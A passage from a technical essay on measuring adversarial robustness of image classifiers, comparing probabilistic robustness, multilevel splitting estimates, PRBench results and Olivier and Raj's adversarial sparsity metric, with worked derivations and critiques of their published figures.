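That component averages zero and has a standard deviation of ε/√3072, or about 0.018ε, so the perturbation has to land ten standard deviations from the average. The normal approximation gives a probability of about 10⁻²³, and the exact formula for a sphere gives 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Drawing from the whole ball instead of its surface hardly changes the probability, because nearly all the volume of a ball in so many dimensions lies near its surface.

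| Distance to the boundary, as a share of ε | Share of random perturbations that succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 4.2% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 18% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 40% | 10⁻¹¹⁸ |

An attacker who knows the gradient needs one step in every row, because the gradient points straight at the boundary when the boundary is flat. An attacker who draws perturbations at random would expect one success in 100 draws if the boundary were at 4.2% of the budget. Even with ten billion draws, they would expect a success only if the boundary were within about 11% of the budget.

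The 18% is a realistic figure for an undefended network. Dong and colleagues measured a median L∞ distance of 0.002 on their undefended network. For a flat boundary with normally distributed weights, the L2 distance is about 44 times the L∞ distance. That gives 0.088, which is 18% of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Real boundaries curve, so the true share could be much larger or smaller than in the table.

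The same geometry explains why probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy so little. Robey and colleagues prove that, for two normally distributed classes, the best linear classifier at tolerance ρ depends on the distance from an input at which a flat boundary cuts off a share ρ of the allowed perturbations. At ρ = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions, that distance is 4.2% of ε, compared with the full ε for complete robustness. For any fixed ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0, the extra error compared with the best ordinary classifier shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

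### Estimating very rare successes

Evaluators can estimate such small probabilities by splitting them into larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a technique called multilevel splitting. They score each perturbation by s, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so a perturbation succeeds when s reaches zero. The procedure runs as follows:

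1. Draw a large number of random perturbations, for instance 10,000.
2. Set a level that only the best tenth of them reach.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy through many small random steps, such as 1,000, and reject any step that leaves the budget or falls below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. Estimating a probability of 10⁻²³ takes about 23 rounds, each with a survival rate of one in ten. With the settings above, that requires roughly 230 million model evaluations, which is many for one image but far fewer than 10²³.

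If no successful perturbation exists, s never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. With that minimum, the procedure would return zero for the flat boundary above if it lay at 40% of the budget, although PGD would cross it easily.

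One test of multilevel splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established which of 500 safety properties the network could violate. Multilevel splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one, while plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of them. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On image classifiers, including a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. The estimates for the rarest events, for which the method is most needed, could not be checked this way.

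### Random and worst-case results across 229 models

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods using 229 models across ten architectures and seven datasets. It reports accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD, AutoAttack and C&W (Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on score differences). It also reports average probabilistic robustness, ProbAcc at three tolerance levels, training time, and the gap between results on training and test images.

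Zhang and colleagues draw only 100 random perturbations per image, which makes the test imprecise at the strictest tolerance. If 2% of perturbations fool the model on an image, that image should fail at ρ = 0.01, but there is about a 40% chance that at most one of the 100 draws succeeds and the image passes.

They also compute ProbAcc only over images that the model classifies correctly before perturbation. They criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including misclassified images, because a model that stays wrong under noise is not usefully robust. But in Robey and colleagues' published formula, a misclassified image counts as a failure, so including it lowers the score. Counting only correctly classified images isolates the effect of the noise, while counting all images reflects what a user would experience.

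The choice changes the ranking. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random perturbations up to 0.03 in L∞. The last column multiplies ProbAcc by accuracy on unaltered images to approximate the share of all images that pass. Zhang and colleagues introduced KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training that uses an attack designed to change the model's output probabilities as much as possible.

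| Training | Unaltered images | Accuracy under C&W | ProbAcc(0.01), correctly classified images | ProbAcc(0.01), all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.00% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.00% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 49.18% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 50.84% | 98.22% | 81.9% |
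| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 47.06% | 98.14% | 85.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods designed to improve it. The adversarially trained models score highest among correctly classified images, but simple noise training scores highest among all images, where the standard network also beats two of the three adversarially trained ones. The gain is not free at this noise level, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about 7 to 12 points.

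The conclusion is better supported at larger noise levels. For correctly classified images, the label stayed the same under 47.07% of random perturbations of up to 0.12 with the standard network, 70.48% with noise training and 94.85% with PGD training. Multiplying these rates by accuracy on unaltered images gives about 45%, 66% and 80%, so PGD training scores highest on both measures.

The two papers report different results for CVaR training, Robey and colleagues' method. In their experiments it beat noise training by nine points, but in *PRBench* it scored six points lower than noise training when all images were counted. The *PRBench* version also kept 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 0% under C&W, so it seemed resistant to PGD only because that attack was weak.

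Adversarial training improved both random and worst-case results, at least on correctly classified images, while noise training improved only the random results. Olivier and Raj, citing Robey and colleagues, describe probabilistic and adversarial robustness as largely uncorrelated. That seems too strong as a general claim, but high probabilistic robustness is poor evidence that a model can resist an attacker. An undefended large vision transformer passed the 1% tolerance on 96.34% of the CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%.

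The random measure also does not distinguish between strong defences. The six adversarial training methods scored between 97.85% and 98.22% at the 1% tolerance, while their accuracies under AutoAttack ranged from 44.77% to 49.05%. The method with the highest AutoAttack accuracy had the second-lowest score on the random measure.

### Random faults and attackers who search

When perturbations arise by chance, the share that fools the model is the right measure. Webb and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose maker can hardly expect perfect robustness but must decide whether the risk is acceptable. If one random perturbation in a million causes an error, a billion perturbed images will produce about a thousand errors. A worst-case accuracy of 0% would not help the maker estimate that number.

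The calculation needs a realistic distribution of perturbations. In *PRBench*, the standard network kept its answer for 47.07% of uniform perturbations up to 0.12, but for 30.60% of Gaussian ones with the same limit. Sampling uniformly within an L∞ budget is convenient for benchmarks, but the resulting perturbations may not resemble the faults of any actual camera.

The share is a poor guide to an attacker's chances, because attackers don't choose perturbations at random. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest successful perturbation may matter more than how common such perturbations are. In the flat boundary example, PGD reaches the boundary in one step, although only one random perturbation in 10²³ does. Low probabilistic robustness still weakens a security claim, because an attacker can also guess at random, but high probabilistic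 robustness gives a defender very little assurance unless the attacker can only guess.

### What a smaller share says about partial effectiveness

With uniform draws, v(x) is the volume of the adversarial set divided by the volume of the budget. A defence that lowers v(x) must have removed some successful perturbations, so it is at least partly effective on that image. Plain sampling uses only the model's answers, so masked gradients can't produce a false gain. To check for this kind of partial effectiveness, evaluators should compare v(x) on the same images with and without the defence, because averages and ProbAcc over all images also change with ordinary accuracy.

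Multilevel splitting can detect much smaller changes. Webb and colleagues used it to track an MNIST network's robustness during Wong and Kolter's robust-loss training, which targeted L∞ perturbations up to 0.1. The median share of perturbations within 0.2 that fooled the network fell as training went on. Within 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. Evaluators could compare a model with and without a defence in the same way. But the method needs a model without randomness, and a defence that makes the scores flat or erratic could keep the method from reaching the next level and make the estimate too low.

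Even an accurate estimate of the share can make a small improvement look enormous. Moving the flat boundary from 18% to 20% of the budget cuts the share by a factor of about 200,000. But an attacker using PGD would need a perturbation only 11% longer, which is still just a fifth of the budget.

An unchanged share is even less informative when it comes from plain sampling. If 100 draws per image find no successful perturbation with or without the defence, the defence might have removed nearly all the successful perturbations or none of them. Olivier and Raj avoid this problem by drawing regions of the perturbation budget at random and running an attack inside each one.

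## How does adversarial sparsity measure how hard successful perturbations are to find?

To measure adversarial sparsity, an evaluator confines a strong attack to randomly placed regions of the perturbation budget and looks for the smallest region size at which the attack succeeds. Small regions are enough if almost every point in the budget is near a successful perturbation. If successful perturbations are few, or all lie in one place, most random regions must be large to contain one.

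Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Not all broken defenses are equal*, defined adversarial sparsity for the L2 norm, where the size of a region is measured as an angle. In their 2023 paper, they added an L∞ version, where the size is measured as a number of coordinates.

### An angle for L2

The L2 version considers only perturbations that use the whole budget, so all of them lie on a sphere of radius ε around the image. Let u be a random direction. The spherical cap of angle α around u contains every point on the sphere whose angle to u is at most α. At α = 0 the cap is a single point, at π/2 it is half the sphere, and at π it is the whole sphere. The sparsity in direction u is the smallest angle at which the cap contains a successful perturbation:

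AS(u) = min { α : some δ with ‖δ‖₂ = ε and angle(δ, u) ≤ α fools the model }

AS(u) is the angle, in radians, between a direction u and the nearest successful perturbation on the sphere. The image's adversarial sparsity is the average of AS(u) over random directions, and a higher value means a more robust model.

For any image with at least one successful perturbation on the sphere, this average is at most π/2, or about 1.57. The angle between a random direction and one fixed point averages π/2, and additional successful perturbations cannot increase the angle to the nearest one. The values in Olivier and Raj's histogram for a standard and an adversarially trained network range from 0.03 to 1.56, almost the whole possible range.

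### A number of free values for L∞

In the L∞ version, the allowed perturbations are the corners of a cube, where every colour value moves by exactly +ε or −ε. With n colour values, there are 2ⁿ corners. The evaluator draws a random corner and a random order of the colour values. The attacker may change the first m values in that order, while the rest stay fixed at the random corner. The sparsity is the smallest m that lets the attacker fool the model, averaged over random corners and orders.

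For an image with only four colour values, the random corner might be (+ε, −ε, −ε, +ε) and the random order 3, 1, 4, 2. With m = 2, the attacker can give the third and first values either sign, which allows four corners. With m = 3 there are eight, and with m = 4 there are all sixteen.

### Running the search

For L2, Olivier and Raj find the smallest angle by binary search:

1. Draw a random direction u and set the range of possible angles to run from 0 to π.
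2. Take the angle α in the middle of the range.
3. Run PGD for 20 steps, starting in direction u, and move the perturbation back into the cap of angle α after every step.
4. If PGD fools the model, make α the new upper end of the range. Otherwise, make it the new lower end.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the range has been halved ten times, which narrows it to about 0.003 radians.
6. Do the same for 100 directions and average the resulting angles.

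Moving the perturbation back into the cap takes a little geometry. Let δ′ be the perturbation after a gradient step. The algorithm splits it into a part along u and a part p at right angles to u, then shrinks p if necessary:

p = δ′ − (δ′·u)u

c = min(‖δ′‖₂ sin α / ‖p‖₂, 1)

s = (δ′·u)u + c·p

It then rescales s to the length of δ′, or to ε if δ′ is longer than ε. If δ′ is already inside the cap (for angles up to π/2), c is 1 and the direction of δ′ doesn't change. If δ′ is outside the cap, a smaller p turns it back towards u.

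Olivier and Raj state that the result then makes an angle of exactly α with u, but the printed formula gives a point slightly outside the cap. For example, if α is 0.18 and δ′ makes an angle of 0.30 with u, the result makes an angle of 0.185 with u. Replacing the first term in c with (δ′·u) tan α / ‖p‖₂ would give exactly 0.18. If their program follows the printed formula, the attack searches a slightly larger cap than the one recorded, so the measured sparsity is slightly too low.

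If PGD misses a successful perturbation in the cap it is searching, the measured sparsity is too high. A larger cap contains every smaller one with the same centre, so when PGD fails at angle α, the search rules out all smaller angles and never returns to them. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust, as it also does when measuring accuracy under attack.

The settings above require 100 × 10 × 20 = 20,000 gradients per image. For a ResNet-18, this takes a few seconds on a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, because the card can process many directions at once. 1,000 images take an hour or two. Olivier and Raj found the computation quicker than running APGD with default settings on an image that has no adversarial example. The binary search is the bottleneck, since each step has to wait for the one before. Olivier and Raj suggest trying several angles at once with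 fewer directions, then refining the result, but did not test this.

### How many directions and images?

Olivier and Raj found that they didn't need a huge number of random directions, even in a space of 3,072 dimensions, because the angle hardly depends on the direction. For a given image, the angle's standard deviation across 100 directions was consistently below 0.022. They conclude that the average is accurate to ±0.002 with 95% confidence, but that figure is only one standard error (0.022 divided by the square root of 100). A 95% margin would be about ±0.004.

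The variation between images is much larger. Over 100 images, the undefended network's sparsity had a standard deviation of 0.144 for L2 and 52.8 for L∞. Olivier and Raj average over 1,000 images, so the choice of images gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.009 for L2 and ±3.3 for L∞. Testing two models on the same images should reduce the error in the difference between their sparsities. An evaluator with limited computing time would probably do better with ten directions per image and ten times as many images.

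### Residual sparsity

If a model is robust on an image, no region contains a successful perturbation. Olivier and Raj therefore calculate a model's residual sparsity by averaging sparsity only over the images on which it can be fooled. In their example, a model is robust on 50 images and has a sparsity of 0.3 on another 50, so its accuracy is 50% and its residual sparsity is 0.3.

The paper also mentions giving robust images a maximum value, π for L2 or n for L∞. But π is twice the highest average that a vulnerable image can have, so robust images would dominate the result, which would mostly repeat what accuracy already shows.

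Residual sparsity can also mislead, because a defence can lower it while making every image harder to attack. Suppose a model can be fooled on all ten test images, five with a sparsity of 0.2 and five with 0.6, so its residual sparsity is 0.4. A defence then makes the five images at 0.6 fully robust and raises the others to 0.3. Accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 50%, but residual sparsity falls to 0.3, because the average no longer includes the images that were hardest to attack. Olivier and Raj suggest that a similar effect explains why, among strong defences, higher L∞ accuracy often came with lower residual sparsity. Comparing two models only on images where both can be fooled would avoid the problem, and in this example would show the rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

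For defences with a robust accuracy of 0%, no images drop out for this reason, but images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation can still affect the average. The 2022 definition counts a perturbation as successful if it changes the model's answer, while the published algorithm checks whether the answer is wrong. These two tests are equivalent for images that the model classifies correctly. For an image that the model already misclassifies, the algorithm would usually succeed at every angle it tries and return a value near zero. Evaluators should exclude these images, because otherwise a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy will also appear to lower sparsity.

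### If successful perturbations lie scattered at random

Olivier and Raj work out how sparsity would depend on the number of successful perturbations if k of them lay at random places in the budget, independently of one another. A region that covers a share g of the budget misses each one with probability 1 − g, and misses all of them with probability (1 − g)ᵏ. For L∞, a region with m free values contains 2ᵐ of the 2ⁿ corners, so g is 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ. Adding up the probability that the attacker still fails at each m gives the average sparsity:

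E[AS] = Σ (1 − 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ)ᵏ, where m runs from 0 to n

A region contains one successful corner on average when m = n − log₂ k, so the average should be near that value. Olivier and Raj prove that it lies between (n − log₂ k)/4 and n − log₂ k + 1.6. These limits are too far apart to predict the effect of a particular defence. The paper does not evaluate the sum directly, but doing so gives about n − log₂ k − 0.3 when k is large but far below 2ⁿ.

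Halving the number of successful perturbations therefore adds one free value to the sparsity. A defence that removes 99% of successful perturbations adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6, whatever the starting point. Olivier and Raj's undefended network has an L∞ sparsity of 56.8, so their hypothetical 99% defence would raise it to about 63. A test on 1,000 images could detect this small change.

For L2, the share g is the cap's share of the sphere. For angles up to π/2,

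g(α) = ½ · I(sin²α; (n − 1)/2, ½)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function that rises here from 0 to 1. Olivier and Raj's appendix omits the factor ½. Their source for the cap's area is Li (2011), in *Concise Formulas for the Area and Volume of a Hyperspherical Cap*, who explains that I is the probability that a random point on half the sphere falls in the cap. Cook (2023), in *Area and volume of hypersphere cap*, also writes the area as half the sphere's area times I. A simple check confirms the factor. At α = π/2 the cap is half the sphere, and I is 1, so without the ½ the formula would give the whole sphere. For 3,072 dimensions, the omission changes the sparsity predicted by the scatter model by less than 0.005 radians. It doesn't affect the measured sparsities, because the search uses angles and never computes areas.

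At an angle of 0.18, close to the undefended network's L2 sparsity, the cap covers about 10⁻²²⁹⁶ of the sphere. At 0.19, the cap is about 10⁷¹ times larger. Olivier and Raj therefore report angles rather than areas. According to the 2022 paper, even a small difference in sparsity, if statistically significant, reflects an immense change in the distribution of successful perturbations.

By the same arithmetic, when perturbations are scattered, L2 sparsity barely changes under a partly effective defence. If a difference of 0.01 corresponds to a factor of 10⁷¹, a factor of 100 corresponds to only about 0.0003. The hypothetical 99% defence would raise L2 sparsity from 0.1800 to 0.1803, far too little for the test to detect.

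### If the decision boundary is flat

Successful perturbations in real networks are probably not scattered independently, because slightly changing one usually produces another that also succeeds. The opposite extreme from independent scattering is a flat decision boundary, where all successful perturbations lie on one side. The following derivation is not in Olivier and Raj's papers.

Let the boundary lie at an L2 distance r from the image, with r less than ε, and let w be the direction that leads straight to it. A perturbation of length ε succeeds if its component along w is at least r, which means that its angle to w is at most arccos(r/ε). The successful perturbations therefore form a single cap around w. In n dimensions, a random direction u is almost at right angles to w, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n radians. The angle from u to the edge of the cap is then, on average,

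π/2 − arccos(r/ε) = arcsin(r/ε)

This holds as long as r is well above 2% of the budget. Closer to the boundary, many random directions succeed without any search and count as zero.

| Distance to the boundary, as a share of ε | Predicted L2 sparsity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 18% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 1.12 |
| 100% | 1.57 |

If the boundary is flat, L2 sparsity adds no information beyond the distance to the boundary. A sparsity difference of 0.01 would mean a factor of 10⁷¹ if the perturbations were scattered, but with a flat boundary it may only mean that the boundary has moved from 18% to 19% of the budget.

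The flat boundary also predicts a spread across directions of 1/√3072, or 0.018, which fits Olivier and Raj's finding that the spread stayed below 0.022. Scattered perturbations would give a spread of less than 0.0001 at a sparsity of 0.18, before any error from the search. Both predictions are below 0.022, so the spread can't help decide between them unless Olivier and Raj publish its typical values. The flat-boundary spread would be smaller on a larger image, about 0.003 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values. This supports their claim that high-dimensional inputs don't require more directions.

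For L∞, a similar argument gives n·r/ε, where r is now the L∞ distance. The values fixed at the random corner raise and lower the model's score about equally, so their effects mostly cancel. An attacker who can change a tenth of the values therefore has about a tenth of the effect of the full budget, which is enough if the boundary lies at a tenth of the budget.

Experiments in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) support this rule. They ran PGD on 10,000 ImageNet photographs but let it change only a random subset of the colour values. The other values stayed unchanged instead of moving to a random corner. For L∞, the success rate depended almost entirely on the budget multiplied by the share of values the attack could change. Changing a tenth of the values with ten times the budget worked about as well as changing all of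 them with the original budget. For L2, the square root of the share replaced the share. Godfrey and colleagues derived both rules from a linear classifier and found the same pattern with smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

This is good evidence that ordinary networks behave, on average, as if their boundaries were roughly flat at these distances. But a success rate over thousands of images can hide large differences between individual images. All three networks also had standard training, so the results don't show whether the boundaries of defended models are flat too.

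### What sparsity can add to distance

Sparsity is most useful where the boundary is not flat. Suppose the nearest successful perturbation lies at 18% of the budget, at the tip of a narrow cone that covers only directions within 0.1 radians of w. A random direction is about 1.57 radians from w, so it is about 1.47 radians from the edge of the cone, and the sparsity is about 1.47. A flat boundary at the same distance would give a sparsity of 0.18.

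A defence could also remove most successful perturbations without moving the nearest one. For example, an image might be surrounded by nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class on CIFAR-10, all at the same distance and at right angles to each other. A random direction usually points partly towards at least one of them, so the average angle to the nearest successful perturbation is about 0.027 less than with a single boundary. A defence that eliminated eight of the nine boundaries would remove about 89% of the successful perturbations. The robustness curve would not change, but L2 sparsity would rise by 0.027, which is more than the sampling error for 1,000 images.

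The next table compares how much sparsity rises when a defence removes 99% of the successful perturbations, starting from an L2 sparsity of 0.18. In the flat-boundary case, the defence moves the boundary outwards, and the L∞ figure assumes normally distributed weights. These calculations are not from Olivier and Raj.

| Arrangement | Rise in L2 sparsity | Rise in L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 0.0003 | 6.6 colour values |
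| Beyond one flat boundary | 0.008 | about 85 colour values |

Removing 99% of perturbations can thus produce a rise in sparsity that is easy to see or one that is too small to distinguish from noise. An evaluator can't convert a change in sparsity into a share of perturbations removed without knowing how the perturbations are arranged, but can test whether sparsity adds information beyond distance. If ε times the sine of an image's L2 sparsity is close to the distance that a minimum-norm attack finds, the boundary is behaving as if it were flat, and sparsity adds little. If that product is much larger than the distance, the nearest perturbation is probably isolated.

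Later authors have sometimes misread the unit of sparsity. Guo and colleagues describe sparsity as the proportion of non-adversarial examples among all examples at a given budget. For a flat boundary at 18% of the L2 budget, that proportion differs from 1 by 4 × 10⁻²⁴, while the sparsity is 0.18. Their objection that sparsity considers just one budget applies to a single sparsity value, but not to a plot of sparsity against the budget.

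### Pixels or colour values

It is unclear whether the published L∞ figures count colour values or pixels. Olivier and Raj's definition and proof both free one coordinate at a time, which for a CIFAR-10 image means one of 3,072 colour values. But an earlier abstract of theirs describes the L∞ constraint as "based on the number of pixels", and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels.

A rough check with the flat-boundary formulas suggests that the reported L∞ sparsity counts pixels rather than colour values. The undefended network's L2 sparsity of 0.180 corresponds to an L2 distance of 0.089. If the weights are normally distributed, the L∞ distance is about 0.002, or 6.5% of the 8/255 budget. The attacker would then have to free about 200 colour values or 66 pixels, and Olivier and Raj's figure of 56.8 is closer to the pixel estimate. Their histograms also fit a count of pixels. The L2 values come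 close to the maximum of 1.57, while the largest L∞ value is 796, which is near the maximum for pixels but only a quarter of the maximum for colour values.

Both clues suggest that the experiments counted pixels, though curved boundaries could also explain them. Comparisons between models are valid either way, provided the same program produced all the figures. But counting pixels would change how the figures relate to the number of successful perturbations. Each additional pixel frees three colour values, so in the scatter model a 99% reduction in that number would add only about 2.2 pixels, less than the ±3.3 margin for a single average.

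### Assumptions behind reading sparsity as a count

A higher sparsity means fewer successful perturbations only if they favour no particular direction. A thousand of them bunched tightly together produce almost the same sparsity as one, because a random region has to extend to the same place to include any of them. The assumption fails when the boundary is flat, because every successful perturbation then points broadly towards it.

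The patches of successful perturbations must also have similar local radii in the models being compared. If the radius of each patch grows by 0.05 radians, its edge comes 0.05 radians closer to every direction outside it. L2 sparsity then falls by about 0.05 even though the number of patches is the same.

Sparsity also leaves out perturbations that succeed with less than the full budget when no full-budget perturbation nearby succeeds. For L2, Olivier and Raj defend this restriction by pointing out that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, and that PGD nearly always returns a perturbation of length ε. The restriction is more severe for L∞, because it allows only the corners of the cube, which have no volume. Corners are still a natural place to search, since the best perturbation against a linear model is a corner.

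The restriction may matter for adversarially trained models. For an undefended ResNet-18, L2 sparsity declined slowly towards zero as the budget grew, much as arcsin(r/ε) does, and was still declining long after accuracy had reached zero. For a model adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 0.5, the curve instead had a small peak at 0.5. Olivier and Raj suggest that training had removed some successful perturbations from the surface of the sphere but not from its interior, so a slightly smaller budget made the model easier to fool.

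The peak could also come from residual sparsity. As the budget grows, more images become vulnerable and are added to the average. If the boundary is flat, an image enters with a sparsity close to 1.57, because only a tiny patch of perturbations succeeds at first. If training had moved many boundaries to a distance of about 0.5, as Risse and colleagues suspected for other models, many images with high sparsity would enter the average near that budget. Plotting sparsity for a fixed set of images would show which explanation is right.

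### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues, whose defence Athalye and colleagues reduced to 5% accuracy, studied adversarial regions with another geometric measure, local intrinsic dimensionality. It describes how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. If doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵈ, the local dimension is d.

Applied to an adversarial set, such a measure would start at a successful perturbation and count the independent directions in which others lie close by. Sparsity starts at a random perturbation, which usually fails, and measures the distance to the nearest successful one. L2 sparsity is 0.18 for a flat boundary at 18% of the budget and 0.52 for one at 50%, although the successful perturbations fill the same number of dimensions in both cases. A thin curve that winds across the whole sphere has only one dimension,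 but it could come closer to most random directions than a small patch with thousands of dimensions.

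## What did sparsity show about broken defences, and can its verdict be trusted?

Olivier and Raj measured sparsity on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, with and without three old defences that clean the image before classification: JPEG compression, feature squeezing and spatial smoothing. They also combined the last two, because the designers had proposed them as complementary. Two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 0% in every case, so robust accuracy was the same with any of the defences as with none.

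| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | L∞ sparsity | Change in L∞ sparsity | L2 sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 56.8 | – | 0.176 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 80.9 | +24.1 | 0.161 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 60.1 | +3.3 | 0.178 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74% | 77.7 | +20.9 | 0.147 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | 74.5% | 86.6 | +29.8 | 0.174 |

The L∞ figures come from the published paper, and the accuracies and L2 figures come from a preprint of it. The published L2 baseline is 0.180, and none of the defences exceeds it.

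JPEG compression and smoothing raise L∞ sparsity considerably but reduce accuracy on unaltered images by 10.9 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Feature squeezing has almost no effect on either measure.

Olivier and Raj expect a partly effective defence to raise sparsity without raising robust accuracy, and a defence that only masks gradients to raise neither. They conclude that JPEG compression and smoothing protect against some L∞ perturbations, and that any claimed L2 robustness for the three defences is probably due to masked gradients. They also want researchers to revise the view that most broken defences work only by masking gradients. Their conclusion about JPEG compression and smoothing holds up against several objections, but the evidence for their L2 conclusion is much weaker than it seems.

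### Adversarial training and data augmentation for comparison

Adversarial training had a much larger effect, with a sparsity of about 0.55 for L2 and 277 for L∞. The gain from JPEG compression was about a ninth of adversarial training's L∞ gain.

Olivier and Raj also trained networks without any attack but with data augmentation, which alters the training images to make them more varied. These networks had a robust accuracy of 0% too. Cutout blanks out part of an image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and RICAP assembles an image from pieces of four. The figures below are from the preprint:

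| Augmentation | Accuracy on unaltered images | L2 sparsity | L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 0.176 | 59.0 |
| Crop and resize | 93.7% | 0.180 | 63.9 |
| CutMix | 94.6% | 0.184 | 52.7 |
| Mixup | 93.8% | 0.177 | 73.3 |
| Cutout | 94.2% | 0.202 | 66.0 |
| RICAP on half the images | 91.7% | 0.222 | 89.7 |
| RICAP on all images | 92.2% | 0.267 | 111.6 |

RICAP raises L∞ sparsity by about twice as much as JPEG compression does, and it improves ordinary accuracy instead of reducing it. It also raises L2 sparsity. Because RICAP changes only the training, the attack needs no substitute for a blocked gradient, which makes this result easier to trust than those for the preprocessing defences. (A network can still learn to mask its gradients, so it isn't beyond doubt.)

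The text says that every scheme raised L2 sparsity, but in the published table Mixup lowers it. The difference is a few thousandths in either direction, far too small to support either claim.

Olivier and Raj note that, in other researchers' experiments, CutMix was the best augmentation to combine with adversarial training and RICAP the worst. Measured by sparsity under ordinary training, however, RICAP does better than CutMix. Olivier and Raj suspect that some augmentations interfere with adversarial training, and think a version of RICAP without this interference could outperform CutMix. They may be right, but until someone shows this, a gain in sparsity on a weak network is poor evidence that the same technique will help a strong one.

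Two smaller experiments used other networks. A vision transformer had 97% ordinary accuracy, 0% robust accuracy and an L2 sparsity of 0.183, about the same as the ResNet-18 with crop-and-resize training. Olivier and Raj take this as evidence against claims that transformers are more robust. On ImageNet, with an L2 budget of 1.0, an undefended ResNet-50 had a sparsity of 0.194 and an adversarially trained one had a sparsity of 0.415.

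Sparsity also showed a difference between networks at L2 budgets so large that accuracy was zero or nearly zero for both. It was more than five times higher for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 than for the undefended one. Olivier and Raj conclude that adversarial training with a small budget helps even against much larger perturbations. The conclusion seems sound, though distance would probably show the same thing. With a flat boundary, L2 sparsity at a large budget is nearly proportional to distance, so a fivefold ratio in sparsity means about a fivefold ratio in distance. A similar plot for JPEG compression or smoothing would have been more informative, but the paper plots only these two kinds of network.

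### Two versions of the figures

In the prose, Olivier and Raj give the L∞ gains as 20.9 for JPEG compression and 18.7 for smoothing, but the published table gives 24.1 and 20.9. Most of the discrepancy comes from the baseline, which was 59.0 in the preprint and 56.8 in the published table. With the preprint baseline, the gain for smoothing is 77.7 − 59.0 = 18.7, as in the prose. The same subtraction for JPEG compression gives 21.9, so the 20.9 in the prose is probably a slip.

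More seriously, the published table probably compares a baseline measured on 1,000 images with defences measured on 100. The preprint averaged over the first 100 vulnerable test images, while the published paper averages over 1,000. The baseline changed between the two versions, but the L∞ figures for all four defended networks are identical to the last digit. That would be very unlikely if Olivier and Raj had measured them again on ten times as many images.

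This matters for the sampling error. Assuming that sparsity varies as much between images on the defended networks as on the undefended one (a standard deviation of 52.8 for L∞ and 0.144 for L2), and treating the samples as independent, the standard error of an L∞ difference between two networks is

√(52.8²/N₁ + 52.8²/N₂)

This comes to 2.4 with 1,000 images for each network, 5.5 with 1,000 for one and 100 for the other, and 7.5 with 100 for each. The table shows each rise divided by its standard error, and its last column uses the preprint's baseline.

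| Defence | 1,000 images each | 1,000 and 100 images | 100 images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 10.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 8.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | 12.6 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

The gains from JPEG compression and smoothing are unlikely to be due to chance, even in the least favourable column. The spread on the defended networks may be larger than 52.8, which would reduce these ratios somewhat. If every network was tested on the same images, the true standard errors are probably smaller.

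The evidence that feature squeezing adds to smoothing is weaker. Olivier and Raj count the rise from 77.7 to 86.6 as support for the designers' claim that the two defences complement each other, but with 100 images for each figure, the rise is only 1.2 standard errors.

The figures for adversarial training changed much more between versions. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD had a sparsity of 0.364 for L2 and 150 for L∞ in the preprint, but 0.55 and 277 in the published version. Both versions give a robust accuracy of 47.19% at the L∞ budget, so the network appears to be the same. The L∞ change of 127 is too large to be sampling error and suggests that sparsity depends heavily on which images are averaged or on how the search is run. For comparison, the largest gain from any preprocessing defence is about 30.

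### Do the averages cover the same images?

JPEG compression and smoothing make the network misclassify more unaltered images. This alone can change the average sparsity, depending on how the program treats those images.

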